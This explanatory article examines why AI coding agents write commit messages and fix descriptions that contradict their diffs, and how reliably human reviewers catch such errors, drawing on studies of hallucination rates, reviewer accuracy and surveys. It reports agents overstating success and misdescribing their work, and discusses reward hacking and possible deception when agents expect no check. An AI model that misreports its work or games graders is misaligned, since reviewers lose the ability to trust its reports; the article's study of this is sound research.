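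This was one of 45 reports, 41 of which identified real problems, though the scanner had exaggerated how serious most of them were. The maintainer found some of the patches almost exactly what the project needed, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The post doesn't give the number of patches in each group or mention whether any of the explanations misdescribed their patches. In another 2026 post, daniel.haxx.se reports that invented vulnerability reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that current reports were usually accurate but repetitive and hundreds of lines long. A reviewer might easily miss a false sentence in a report that long.

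The same blog has a good example of a side effect stated openly. Before version 8.21.0, released in June 2026, curl mistook a numerical address ending in a dot, such as `192.168.0.1.`, for a host name, so it applied the wrong rule when checking the server's security certificate. The fix removes the dot, and curl now treats the address as if the user had typed it without the dot. The maintainer explains this choice and adds that at least one user had already objected because they expected an error.

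Outsiders also test curl's claims to have fixed vulnerabilities. The maintainer describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who use models to search for similar mistakes or omissions whenever the project announces vulnerabilities and their fixes. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report its less serious vulnerabilities in public, partly so that more of this checking happens before a release.

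## Why do models write explanations that their own diffs contradict?

Models misdescribe code changes even when describing the change is their whole task, so a confused plan or a long session can't be the full explanation. In one test, annotators found false or otherwise faulty content in 14.2% to 21.6% of the commit messages that three small models wrote from a diff. Experimental evidence also supports the idea that models fall back on the kind of message that usually accompanies a change. The evidence for most other suggested causes, including training that rewards work for looking finished, is indirect.

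### Describing a diff and nothing else

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, gave three models the simplest version of the task, which was to read a diff from an open-source project and write a commit message. The models had not written the code, and they had no bug report, plan or earlier conversation that could confuse them. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are small general-purpose language models, while CCT5 is far smaller and was built specifically for code changes. The researchers fine-tuned all three on diffs paired with human-written messages, then labelled 268 messages from each. The table groups some of their labels.

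| Label | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the diff | 17.2% | 19.8% | 13.1% |
| Other hallucination, such as text that contradicts itself | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| **All hallucinations** | **19.5%** | **21.6%** | **14.2%** |
| Needs facts that the diff does not contain | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Too vague to be useful | 15.7% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Accurate and informative | 59.3% | 54.8% | 60.8% |

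About nine in ten of the hallucinated messages conflicted with the diff, either by misdescribing it or by adding something it did not contain. The rates mostly exclude omissions, because a message could leave out part of the change and still count as accurate. They also exclude messages that the annotators could not check against the diff, some of which were probably false.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a message about Nomad, a program that runs software across a group of servers. The servers use a protocol called Raft to agree on shared data. After a serious outage, an operator can write a file called `peers.json` to tell them which servers belong to the group. With the names shortened and the syntax simplified, the diff makes this change:

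```diff
-servers = ReadPeersJSON(file)
+if version < 3:
+    servers = ReadPeersJSON(file)
+else:
+    servers = ReadConfigJSON(file)
```

CCT5 wrote "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". The researchers count this as a misreading. They say the change adds support for versions below 3 and cite the line that contains `< 3`.

But the message seems to be about right, and the researchers seem to have misread the diff. The old code called `ReadPeersJSON` for every version, and the new code still calls it for versions below 3. The only new behaviour is in the `else` branch, which covers version 3 and later. According to a comment in Debian's copy of *peersjson.go*, from the Raft library, `ReadConfigJSON` reads a newer kind of file, for protocol versions that identify servers by ID. The *outage recovery* page from HashiCorp, Nomad's developer, describes a separate file format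 for version 3, with an ID for each server. The human author of the change also described it as adding support for version 3.

A diff marks a line as added even when the programmer has only moved it inside a new condition, so the mistake is easy to make, and a model can be misled in the same way. The example also suggests that some of the other labels may be wrong, so the true rate could be somewhat above or below the published one. In the second of two practice rounds, the annotators' agreement (kappa) on commit messages was only 0.38, although discussion raised it to 0.96.

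These were small models, and the researchers caution that the rates may not apply to newer or commercial ones. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (Ren, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with and without extended reasoning. Two evaluators rated messages for 50 real commits from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. For correctness, 5 meant that the diff or the bug report supported every statement, 3 meant minor errors or unsupported information, and 2 meant major factual errors. The messages that the models wrote from the diff alone averaged 4.55 to 4.65, while the developers' original messages averaged 4.01. Extended reasoning made almost no difference to the scores.

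These averages don't give an error rate, because up to a fifth of the ratings behind an average of 4.60 could be 3 or lower. The human-written messages may also have lost marks for true statements that neither the diff nor the bug report could confirm. Still, newer models seem to describe isolated diffs well. They did less well on completeness, averaging 3.50 when given only the diff. A score of 3 meant that a message omitted important information, and 4 meant that it had only minor omissions.

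### Stock messages

Many code changes resemble earlier ones, and so do their commit messages. A model that has seen thousands of messages such as "Add missing null check" can produce a plausible message without working out what the new line does.

*Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation* (Dong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) examined five older systems trained on Java projects. About 90% of the messages these systems wrote fitted one of four simple patterns, such as "Add … to …", "Remove unused …" or "Fix … in …", compared with about half of the human messages. The systems also scored nearly as well when the researchers removed the code and left only the diff mark at the start of each line, which means much of their score came from the pattern of added and removed lines. The score measured how closely the words matched a human message, which favours safe guesses.

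Dong and colleagues also found that the share of stock messages in a system's output rose with the share in its training data. This is fairly direct evidence that training data is one cause of stock messages, but the models were much simpler than today's.

Stock phrases can also produce specific false claims. In an example from *HalluJudge*, a model reviewed a diff that had nothing to do with databases and warned of SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a diff added a setting called `orderPath`, and CCT5 recommended using that name "instead of orderPathKey", a name that did not appear in the code. The lines just above the new setting defined `likeKey` and `matchKey`, so CCT5 may have continued their pattern.

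Liu and colleagues used *feature attribution* to estimate how strongly each part of a diff affected each part of the generated text. Commit messages were less likely to be hallucinated when the changed lines had a stronger influence, as measured with CCT5. One diff added the value `false` to a function call, but Qwen2.5's review comment suggested passing `tlsClientConfig`, which both the old and the new code already passed. The highest attribution score in that diff was 0.137, and `false` scored only 0.009. The link between weak influence and hallucination is a correlation, so a difficult diff could be responsible for both.

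Ren and colleagues experimented with newer models, varying what the models received along with the diff. The table averages the evaluators' scores across the four model settings.

| The model received | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The diff | 4.60 | 3.50 |
| The diff and the bug report or feature request | 4.63 | 3.66 |
| The diff and a summary of that report | 4.61 | 3.70 |
| The diff, the report and a similar past commit | 4.41 | 3.23 |
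| (Developers' original messages) | 4.01 | 3.18 |

Adding the past commit, with its message and bug report, made the models' messages more like those the developers had written. BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rose by 29.5% on average. But correctness fell by 0.10 to 0.27 points, depending on the setting. The researchers suggest that the example may have led models to include unrelated details or overlook parts of the new change. The drop in correctness is small and comes from two people rating 50 commits, but it appeared in all four settings, and the example was the only thing that changed.

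Agents often read a project's recent commits to match its style, so the same effect may apply to them. If it matters, asking an agent to write its description before it sees other commit messages should reduce false claims.

### Reasons that the diff doesn't contain

Commit messages written by people often say why a change was made, and the code often doesn't show the reason. For example, "Retry the request because the payment server drops connections" refers to an event that the diff doesn't show. A model trained on such messages learns to give reasons, and when it has only the diff, it has to guess them.

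The results from Liu and colleagues fit this account. The two general-purpose models wrote roughly three times as many uncheckable messages as CCT5, partly because CCT5 wrote more vague ones. All three models contradicted the diff more often in review comments, which usually point out a problem, than in commit messages (23.9% to 26.5% of comments, compared with 13.1% to 19.8% of messages). The researchers suggest that review is harder because it requires more than the diff directly shows. Stating a root cause is similar, since the cause may be in code outside the diff.

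Neither result proves that learning from human reasons causes the errors. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model on the same diffs, one with the original messages and one with the reasons deleted. If both copies then made equally many false claims about the code, something else would be causing the errors.

### Descriptions of the request or the plan

Besides its diff, an agent repairing a bug has the bug report, its own plan, and messages it wrote along the way. Any of these may describe a change that differs from the final one.

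Suppose the report about `upload_path` had asked for a fix that "resolves the path, checks it against the upload directory and adds tests". The agent adds its one-line check for two dots and then writes its description. It could most easily take the wording from the report, which already describes a fix for this bug clearly. The description would then contain both phantom changes from the constructed example.

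GitHub designed Copilot to use the user's prompt as the first title of a draft pull request, so the title could describe the request rather than the actual change. Whether models also copy requests into their explanations of their own accord is less clear. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, adding the bug report or feature request barely changed the correctness of the commit messages. That is some evidence that models don't do this, but the experiment could easily have missed the problem. The evaluators accepted a statement if either the diff or the report supported it, so a claim copied from the report could count as correct even if it didn't match the code. The commits were also finished work that developers had linked to a single report, so most of them probably did what the report asked. A better test would use commits that complete only part of a request and grade the messages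 against the diff alone.

Plans also change while an agent works. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied the full history of a 21,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote over several weeks, following a person's instructions. Two language models checked Claude's statements to the user against the code, the project's history and the session logs. Of 712 checked statements about a proposed or completed fix, 107 described a change that the user never adopted, and another 40 described one that Claude later revised, partly abandoned or undid. Together these are about a fifth of the statements. A closing report assembled from such statements could easily describe work that isn't in the code, though Leith didn't measure how often that happened.

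In one case, by contrast, Claude corrected its explanation before writing the commit message. It had correctly predicted which nine fields its edit would change in the program's output, but had attributed some of the results to the wrong part of the program. Thirteen minutes later, while investigating test failures, it worked out that the other part was responsible.

In the same study, Claude wrote code in 105 episodes. In 3 of them, it made a correct change but forgot to update a test or script that depended on the old behaviour. A test run then failed, and Claude fixed the problem. An outdated description doesn't make a test fail, so the agent has to reread it to notice the mistake.

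### Descriptions assembled from commit messages

When a pull request contains several commits, an agent can write the description by joining the commit messages without rereading the combined diff. If the first commit adds a check and the third removes it, the description may still list the check as part of the change.

Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents rely on individual commits in this way. Of the features they tested, commit message length best predicted whether an agent's description was good. Descriptions tended to score well when the commit messages averaged at least 13 words. But they defined a good description as one that closely resembled its commit messages, and longer messages contain more detail for a description to match, whether or not the agent copied them. Their prediction model also identified only 31.9% of the good descriptions.

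That explanation can't apply to most agent pull requests (PRs) in the data, because the median agent PR had one commit, so there were usually no commits to combine. The median for people's PRs was two. When a PR has a single commit, its description and commit message may share an error because the agent wrote both from the same mistaken idea of the change.

Ogenrwot and Businge measured high similarity between descriptions and diffs, but this can't settle the question because one false sentence hardly affects the similarity. A more informative test would have an agent describe the same multi-commit PR twice, once with only the commit messages and once with only the final diff. If false claims were equally common in both descriptions, assembling text from commit messages would not be the main problem.

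### Predicting what code does

A description can make claims about the text of the code, such as "this adds a condition to `upload_path`", and about its behaviour, such as "uploads can no longer escape the directory". To get claims about behaviour right without running the program, a model has to work out what it would do for many inputs.

In the project Leith studied, Claude's statements were most accurate when they reported a single fact, such as a count or a test result, and slightly less accurate when they explained how code worked or why something had failed.

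| What the statement did | Accurate, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | Accurate, judged by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a single fact | 2,321 of 2,461 (94.3%) | 2,305 of 2,443 (94.4%) |
| Explained how existing code works | 381 of 418 (91.1%) | 376 of 420 (89.5%) |
| Diagnosed the cause of a problem | 275 of 308 (89.3%) | 275 of 304 (90.5%) |

A person checked 400 of the judges' verdicts and agreed with at least 93% in every category. The figures come from one unusual project, a tool that recovers data formats from Apple's compiled software. The gap between facts and explanations is only three to five percentage points, so many errors in simple factual statements have other causes.

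In one of the wrong predictions, Claude told the user that raising the tool's limit on scanned instructions from 1,000 would recover some missing values and that changing any other constant would not help. When the user asked for a test, Claude ran the tool on 752 lists of values with limits of 1,000, 4,000 and 30,000, and the higher limits recovered nothing. The fault was in how the tool decoded a particular kind of jump in the program. Without the test, the explanation "raises the scan limit to recover missing values" would have described the diff accurately but misstated its effect.

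Cai and colleagues' tracing experiment also supports this explanation, since most of the worst predictions went wrong at branches in the program. Security claims often depend on which branch runs. If mispredicting execution is an important cause of false descriptions, agents that run the code on the relevant inputs before writing should make fewer false claims about behaviour but about as many about which lines they changed.

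Reports with more statements are also more likely to contain an error. If each statement had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, a report with ten statements would have a 46% chance of containing at least one error. Between 21.6% and 23.0% of Claude's responses had at least one inaccurate statement, depending on the judge, even without counting statements about fixes. Real errors aren't independent, however. In Yang and colleagues' random sample of work reports, a small group contained most of the false claims. An agent that misunderstands the task will probably make several false statements about it.

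### Long sessions

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the coding tool may *compact* it, replacing the earlier part with a summary. If the summary records that the agent added a check but not that it later removed the check, the agent could mistakenly report that the check is part of the fix.

The project that Leith studied ran to 678 instructions over 25 sessions, and the user asked for compaction 19 times. But lost history is unlikely to have caused some of Claude's errors, because they came so soon after the relevant evidence. For example, Claude calculated exact counts of how often four low-level functions ran in a test, and the highest was 296,681. Thirty-three seconds later, it told the user that they ran "millions of times".

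Another error does involve an early step. The user couldn't find a file Claude had mentioned, and Claude explained that the file was in its own separate workspace. Twelve lines later, Claude ran the same command in that workspace and got the same "file not found" error. The file had never existed, because every earlier attempt to create it had silently failed during a fault in one of Claude's tools. Claude may have lost track of those attempts or never noticed that they failed.

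The study doesn't compare error rates in short and long sessions. Its logs are public, so other researchers could check whether statements about the same early steps become less accurate after compaction. Comparing sessions only by length would be less useful, because difficult tasks tend to take longer and would produce more errors anyway.

### Rewards for work that looks finished

Developers train coding models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reward hacking* is when a model learns to get a high score without doing what its developers intended.

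Training could fail to correct false descriptions, or even encourage them. If the grader runs hidden tests on a patch and ignores the text, a false report doesn't lower the reward. For example, if 60 of 100 attempts pass and all 100 reports claim success, training does not correct the 40 false reports. If a person or another model also scores the report but doesn't compare it with the diff or the command log, a report that falsely claims the patch includes regression tests could score higher than one that admits there are none. Training would then encourage the false claim.

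Agents' errors are consistent with this idea. Most of the false claims Yang and colleagues classified overstated success, and the *AgentSWE* audit found contradictions only in reports that claimed completion. But the same pattern could arise without any reward for appearing finished. An agent will usually report a test failure it sees but will report success if it misses a problem, so most honest mistakes about finished work would also be overstatements.

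Models can write false descriptions without reward hacking. CCT5 learned by imitating existing code and messages, with no reward for completing a repair, and 19.5% of its messages still contained hallucinations. But this result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning adds to the problem in a modern agent.

Neither study varied the training. To test the idea, a developer could train two copies of the same model on the same repair tasks and penalise one for claims that its diff or log contradicts. If both copies made equally many false claims, the reward for finished-looking work would probably not be the cause. The test would also have to check that the penalised copy hadn't learned to write vague reports.

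### Explanations composed after the fact

The calculations a language model uses to produce a patch leave no readable account of why it chose one line over another. When the model then writes "I used a length check because the input can be empty", it is generating new text that fits the patch and the conversation. The stated reason may be plausible without being the one that determined the patch.

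An explanation written after the change can still describe the diff perfectly if the model reads the diff carefully, and people also write most commit messages after the code. Writing the explanation afterwards is mainly a problem for claims about the model's own choices, such as "I considered checking the resolved path but rejected it for speed". A reviewer can't check that claim against the diff. The log may show that the model wrote about the alternative, but not that it rejected it for speed.

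Claude's explanation for the missing file is the kind we would expect from this process. It was a sensible general reason why a user might not find a file, and it fitted the complaint, but it had no connection with what had happened. When the command failed, Claude briefly suggested that the file had been deleted during a long wait. That was also wrong, and Claude didn't check it either. But these explanations were about events on a computer, not Claude's reasons for a choice, so they can't show whether Claude describes its own decisions accurately.

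Feature attribution gets somewhat closer to the computation because it estimates which parts of the input affected the text. The `tlsClientConfig` comment shows that a fluent remark about a change can depend very little on the line that changed. But the method is only approximate, and Liu and colleagues applied it to models describing other people's code.

An experiment on repairs would have to change something that determines the patch. For example, researchers could edit a bug report to include a comment that points to the wrong function. If the agent then edits that function and explains that it found the fault by tracing the program, its explanation omits the comment that led it there. If agents regularly mentioned the comment in such cases, that would be evidence against the idea that their explanations are detached from their choices.

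### Mistake or deception?

A false statement is deceptive if the agent has the correct information and writes something else in order to mislead. Correct information in the session isn't enough to show deception, because the agent may have failed to use it.

Claude's misstatement of the call counts looks like carelessness rather than deliberate exaggeration. Claude had the right numbers 33 seconds before it wrote "millions", and two and a half minutes after the false statement, it wrote the correct counts into a report file that later became part of the project. If Claude had been trying to hide the numbers, it would hardly have saved them where the user could read them. Its wrong explanation of the missing file also looks careless. Claude ran the command that disproved it in the same session, apparently without noticing the contradiction.

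Agents often admit an error when a user challenges them, but this is weak evidence of honesty. Yang and colleagues' main collection contains only cases that ended in an admission or correction, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents persist in an error. Models also tend to agree with users, which may be why they accept the challenge.

An agent that made more false claims when it expected nobody to check them would be stronger evidence of deception. Researchers could give agents identical tasks and tell some that a reviewer will rerun every test, and others that nobody will. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both groups, unless the warning makes agents check their work more carefully. To rule that out, researchers could give these messages only after the agents finish their work, just before they write the report. If agents that expected no check still made more false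 claims, carelessness in the work itself could not explain the difference, although the warning might still make agents reread their logs before reporting. Comparing how much each group rereads would help distinguish that effect from deception.

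## How often do reviewers notice?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often reviewers notice a false description of a fix. Such a test would show reviewers diffs with false descriptions and count how many object. In the nearest experiment, 86 Python programmers judged short machine-written claims about what a function does, not descriptions of fixes. They recognised 74% of the correct claims but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Surveys and review records give weaker evidence. Reviewers say they distrust AI-written changes and check them more carefully, but most pull requests from AI agents seem to get no review.

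### Judging a machine-written claim

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people judge assertions, which are lines of code that state a condition and raise an error if it is false. The experiment used postconditions, assertions that state what must be true of a function's result. The researchers took 26 short Python functions and paired each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition from older OpenAI models. Each participant saw ten pairs of a function and a postcondition. They could assume that the function worked, and they had to say whether the postcondition described it correctly and how confident they were.

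One of the functions takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. With the names shortened, this is its incorrect postcondition:

```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

Here `a` and `b` are the two lists and `ret` is the function's result. If `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. But the assertion counts the 1 in `a` twice, so it compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]` and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this line recognised that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct postcondition for the same function, the widest gap for any function.

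Across all the functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. The study's odds ratio of 2.94 means that the odds of a right answer were about three times as high for a correct postcondition as for an incorrect one. Random guessing would also have caught half of the incorrect postconditions, but participants were not just guessing, because they accepted correct postconditions more often than incorrect ones (74% compared with 51%). They could tell the two apart to some extent and leaned towards accepting.

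These programmers had a recall of 49% and a specificity of 74%. If reviewers did equally well on 100 descriptions, 20 of them bad, they would catch about 10 of the bad ones and wrongly object to about 21 of the good ones, so only about a third of their objections would be right.

Participants' confidence averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the postcondition was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Experience, Python skill and use of language models didn't predict accuracy either.

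Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one. More careful checking may find more errors, or people who already suspect an error may spend extra time confirming it. A smaller study by the same researchers, in which ten programmers talked through their reasoning, fits the second explanation better. The programmers judged a postcondition incorrect 29 times. In 18 of those cases they worked through an input that would break it, 14 times to confirm a suspicion they already had, so people who don't suspect an error may never look for one.

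### What the comments did

Most of the postconditions came with a machine-written comment in plain English. Some comments matched the postcondition exactly, and others were deliberately wrong in one of three ways. These errors resemble those in fix descriptions, although Kaufman and colleagues do not make the comparison in the third column.

| Comment | How it differs from the assertion | Nearest error in a fix description | Estimated time per answer |
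|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 94.3 s |
| Exact | Says the same thing | None | 114.5 s |
| Over-specified | Describes a condition that the code doesn't check | Phantom change | 109.6 s |
| Under-specified | Leaves out a condition that the code checks | Omitted change | 111.8 s |
| Incorrect | Does both | Both | 105.3 s |

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that comments would help. Participants spent about 20 seconds longer on a postcondition with an exact comment than on one with no comment.

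Participants judged 54.3% of postconditions correctly when they had an under-specified comment, compared with 62.7% when they had no comment. The researchers call that difference anecdotal, but accuracy was significantly lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, *p* = 0.037). Participants were still more confident on average with an under-specified comment (4.25) than with none (3.99). The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy from the other two kinds of bad comment.

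If this pattern is real, omissions mislead people more than invented claims do. A reader can check a claimed condition against the code, but nothing in the text prompts them to look for a condition it leaves out. The evidence is thin, though, because the *p*-value is just below 0.05 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The participants also judged the assertion, with the comment as an aid, and never had to say whether the comment was accurate. The experiment therefore shows how bad explanations affect people's judgment of code, but not how often people notice that an explanation is bad.

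### How close are assertions to fix descriptions?

Like a sentence in an AI-written fix description, an AI-written assertion sounds plausible, and the reader has to decide whether the accompanying code supports it.

Some false descriptions should be easier to catch than the wrong assertions were. In the talking-aloud study, people did well when they could compare the text and the assertion clause by clause. One participant noticed this way that an incorrect postcondition didn't require three numbers to be integers. A reviewer can check "Adds regression tests for traversal attempts" just as directly, by looking for a test file. The claim that `upload_path` "resolves the requested path" is harder to check, because the reader has to know what resolving a path involves to see that searching for two dots doesn't do it.

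Other differences suggest that reviewers would do worse than the participants. The participants were told to look for errors, and half of the postconditions were wrong. Pull request reviewers get no such instruction, and clear mismatches are rare, so most descriptions they read will be fine. The participants also knew that the function was correct, whereas in a real fix the patch and the description can both be wrong. Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex code to make the problem worse, though they tested only single functions.

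Results also varied widely between functions. For one that checks whether brackets match, the average pattern was reversed, with participants catching the incorrect postcondition 82.4% of the time but recognising the correct one only 18.2% of the time. A different set of 26 functions could easily produce a wider or narrower gap.

### What reviewers say they check

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. They recruited respondents by writing to developers who had reviewed code in projects with agent pull requests and in other established open-source projects, and by advertising on LinkedIn. Most respondents (78.2%) had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes, so the survey compares each person's two answers.

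| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Asks for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change stays uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
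| Wants a clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for explanations. Even when a person had written the explanation, few reviewers approved a change based on it, so that share could not fall much.

Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on each, with 1 meaning the most time. Understanding the intent from the PR description had an average rank of 2.98 for human-written changes and 4.01 for AI-written ones. Running the code moved up, from 5.98 to 4.91. A reviewer who spends less time on the description and more on running the code is probably less likely to be misled by a false sentence into approving a bad patch, but also less likely to notice that the sentence is false.

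The survey did not ask whether respondents had ever challenged a claim in a description. The nearest evidence comes from an open-ended question about what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 158 people who said they were harder, 25 (15.8%) complained of weak or misleading evidence, a category that covers tests and comments as well as descriptions. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." So some reviewers doubt the text, but far more respondents (64) complained that the AI lacked knowledge of the project.

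Reviewers also seem to want more explanation for AI-written changes, as long as it comes from a person. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a revision without asking for further explanation if it had passed the project's automatic checks. For refactoring, 146 respondents rated the AI-written revision lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the counts were 81 and 39. The question about AI always came second, which may have encouraged people to mark a difference, and the paper treats the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

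Reviewers' survey answers may not match what they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect on their decisions. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### Confident agents

Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, ran workshops with 17 practitioners who had reviewed AI-written changes across several files. The participants wrote 64 notes about the difficulties of reviewing them, grouped the notes under trust, lack of control, quality and user interface, and voted on whether each group was easy, annoying or dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes.

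Two of the complaints are relevant to false descriptions. The first is that agents sound very sure of the whole solution, including its doubtful parts. The researchers conclude that reviewers fall back to reading every line, because any line could be wrong. The second is that agents can reverse themselves completely when a user challenges them, which makes it less useful to ask the author about a change, as reviewers ordinarily do.

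When the researchers sorted the notes by topic, five were about lack of trust and only two about trusting too much. But people who believe a false statement usually don't know it's false, so self-reports mostly contain the errors that someone caught. The same applies to *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), in which practitioners described machine-written repairs whose justification seemed reasonable although the change made no sense. Their comments show that reviewers sometimes notice such cases, but nobody can count the cases they missed.

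*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) came closer to observing missed errors, because the researchers could check some of what their 14 interviewees said against logs of what they had done. The researchers can't estimate how often scientists overlook errors in generated code or in explanations of it, but they saw enough cases to think it is not rare. One interviewee saw no need to run generated code because they thought ChatGPT could run it. Anyone who assumes the tool has already run the code will probably also believe a written claim that it did.

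### Explanations, trust and agreement

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people who knew Python, including 16 software developers and 8 students, nine small changes each from an open-source project. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with written feedback as well, and three with the feedback and further explanations attached to particular lines of code.

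| What participants saw | Trust (1 to 5) | Agreed with the AI | Time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 s |
| Recommendation and feedback | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 s |
| Recommendation, feedback and line-by-line explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 s |

Trust rose with the amount of explanation, though the only significant difference was between the fullest explanations and none. Agreement peaked in the middle, and the only significant difference was between feedback and none. The researchers suggest that short feedback makes a verdict seem reasonable, while detailed explanations give people something to dispute. Every comment that disputed or doubted the AI's reasoning came from the condition with the fullest explanations.

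All nine recommendations matched the project's decisions, so agreeing was always correct, and the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch a wrong recommendation. Participants' doubts sometimes led them to the wrong answer. One person accepted a change that the project had rejected, after noticing that the AI's argument seemed to contradict its recommendation to reject it. That person may have found a flaw in the explanation or misread it, but even a real inconsistency in the text would be a poor guide to whether the code is good.

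Participants who had feedback probably skimmed it, the code or both. The feedback averaged 320 words per change. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed, it would take 80 of the 148 seconds that participants spent, leaving little more than a minute for the code and the decision. Participants without feedback took no less time. Because of a flaw in how the researchers shuffled the tasks, some changes appeared more often in one condition than in others, so the nine changes themselves may account for part of the differences between conditions.

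Liking an explanation is weak evidence that it helps. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) found that programmers rated a language model's rewrites of Python's error messages as more readable and less demanding than the originals, but it warns that explanations that feel clearer may not improve repairs.

### What review records contain

Often there may be no reviewer to notice a wrong explanation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of AI-written and human-written pull requests from the same projects in the AIDev dataset. Most of the AI-written ones received no review. AI agents dominated the reviews that took place, and people often took part by giving instructions to an agent instead of assessing the change themselves. Human-written pull requests were more likely to be reviewed only by people.

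A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so these records can't show how often people notice false descriptions. The lower acceptance rate of mismatched pull requests can't show this either.

### Trusting the prose or ignoring it

Reviewers may rely on a fix description and miss its errors, or they may read the diff and pay little attention to the description.

The first account has some experimental support. Participants in the study by Gao and colleagues agreed with the AI far more often with written feedback than without it. In 31 of the 50 judgments that Kaufman and colleagues recorded in their think-aloud study, people read the English text first, formed an expectation from it and then checked the code against that expectation. But if people simply believed the text, the comments that claimed too much should have done clear damage in the main experiment, and they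 apparently didn't.

The second account fits what reviewers say about themselves and the finding that comments made little difference overall. But it doesn't fit the extra 11 to 20 seconds participants took when there was a comment, which they evidently read. Setting the text aside didn't make them good judges of code either, since they were no better at catching incorrect postconditions without a comment than with one.

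The evidence suggests that people read the explanation, and that it gives them a sense of what the code does and can make them more confident, but does little to help them find mistakes. They may rely on it more when the change is large. A reviewer can check a three-line patch without help, but will need the description to navigate a change to forty files.

Both accounts predict that reviewers will miss false descriptions. With the one-line patch to `upload_path`, a reviewer who trusts the description approves the patch, believing that it checks the resolved path. A reviewer who reads only the diff sees that the patch searches for two dots and may well reject it, which is the right decision. But if that reviewer thinks the check is good enough and merges the patch, the false description goes into the project's history, where a later developer may read it and assume that absolute paths are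 safe. To notice the error, someone has to compare the description with the diff.

An experiment could test whether reviewers rely on the description by giving different groups the same diff with an accurate description, one with a phantom change (a change not in the diff), one with an omission, or no description. If reviewers rely on the text, they should accept a bad patch more often with the phantom change than with no description. If they ignore it, their decisions should be the same in all four groups. The experimenters would also have to ask reviewers afterward which sentences were false, because a reviewer can reach the right verdict without noticing the false ones.

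### What a careful check costs

The annotators who labelled repair explanations for Nguyen Tung and colleagues spent an average of 183 seconds on each. They had the developers' patch as a guide, which a reviewer of a new fix doesn't have. At that pace, labelling the 1,756 explanations would take each annotator about 89 hours.

The time it takes to find one bad explanation depends on how common they are. In that set, where 69.3% were incorrect, a reviewer who caught every error would find one every four and a half minutes. If only 4.6% of descriptions were misaligned, the rough upper estimate for agents' pull requests, finding one would take 66 minutes. At the published rate of 1.7%, it would take three hours. If reviewers caught only half of the errors, as the programmers did with incorrect assertions, each of these times would double. Comparing a description with its diff may be quicker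 than judging a diagnosis, so the 66-minute and three-hour estimates could be too high. Still, a maintainer who checks every description carefully will spend most of that time on accurate ones.

Reviewers can find cruder errors without reading the diff closely. Gong and colleagues recommend looking for an empty diff, leftover template text, and a description that seems too short for the amount of code changed. These checks take seconds, but the false description of `upload_path` would pass all three.

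Practitioners working with Heander and colleagues proposed a tool that would divide a large change into the smallest pieces that still work on their own and link each piece to the parts of the request and the agent's reasoning that led to it. A reviewer could then check each claim against a few lines of code. In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected the tool to reduce the effort of reviewing and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging what to trust. Respondents had seen only an animated demonstration, so the results don't show whether the tool would help them find more errors.

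## Can software detect a false explanation?

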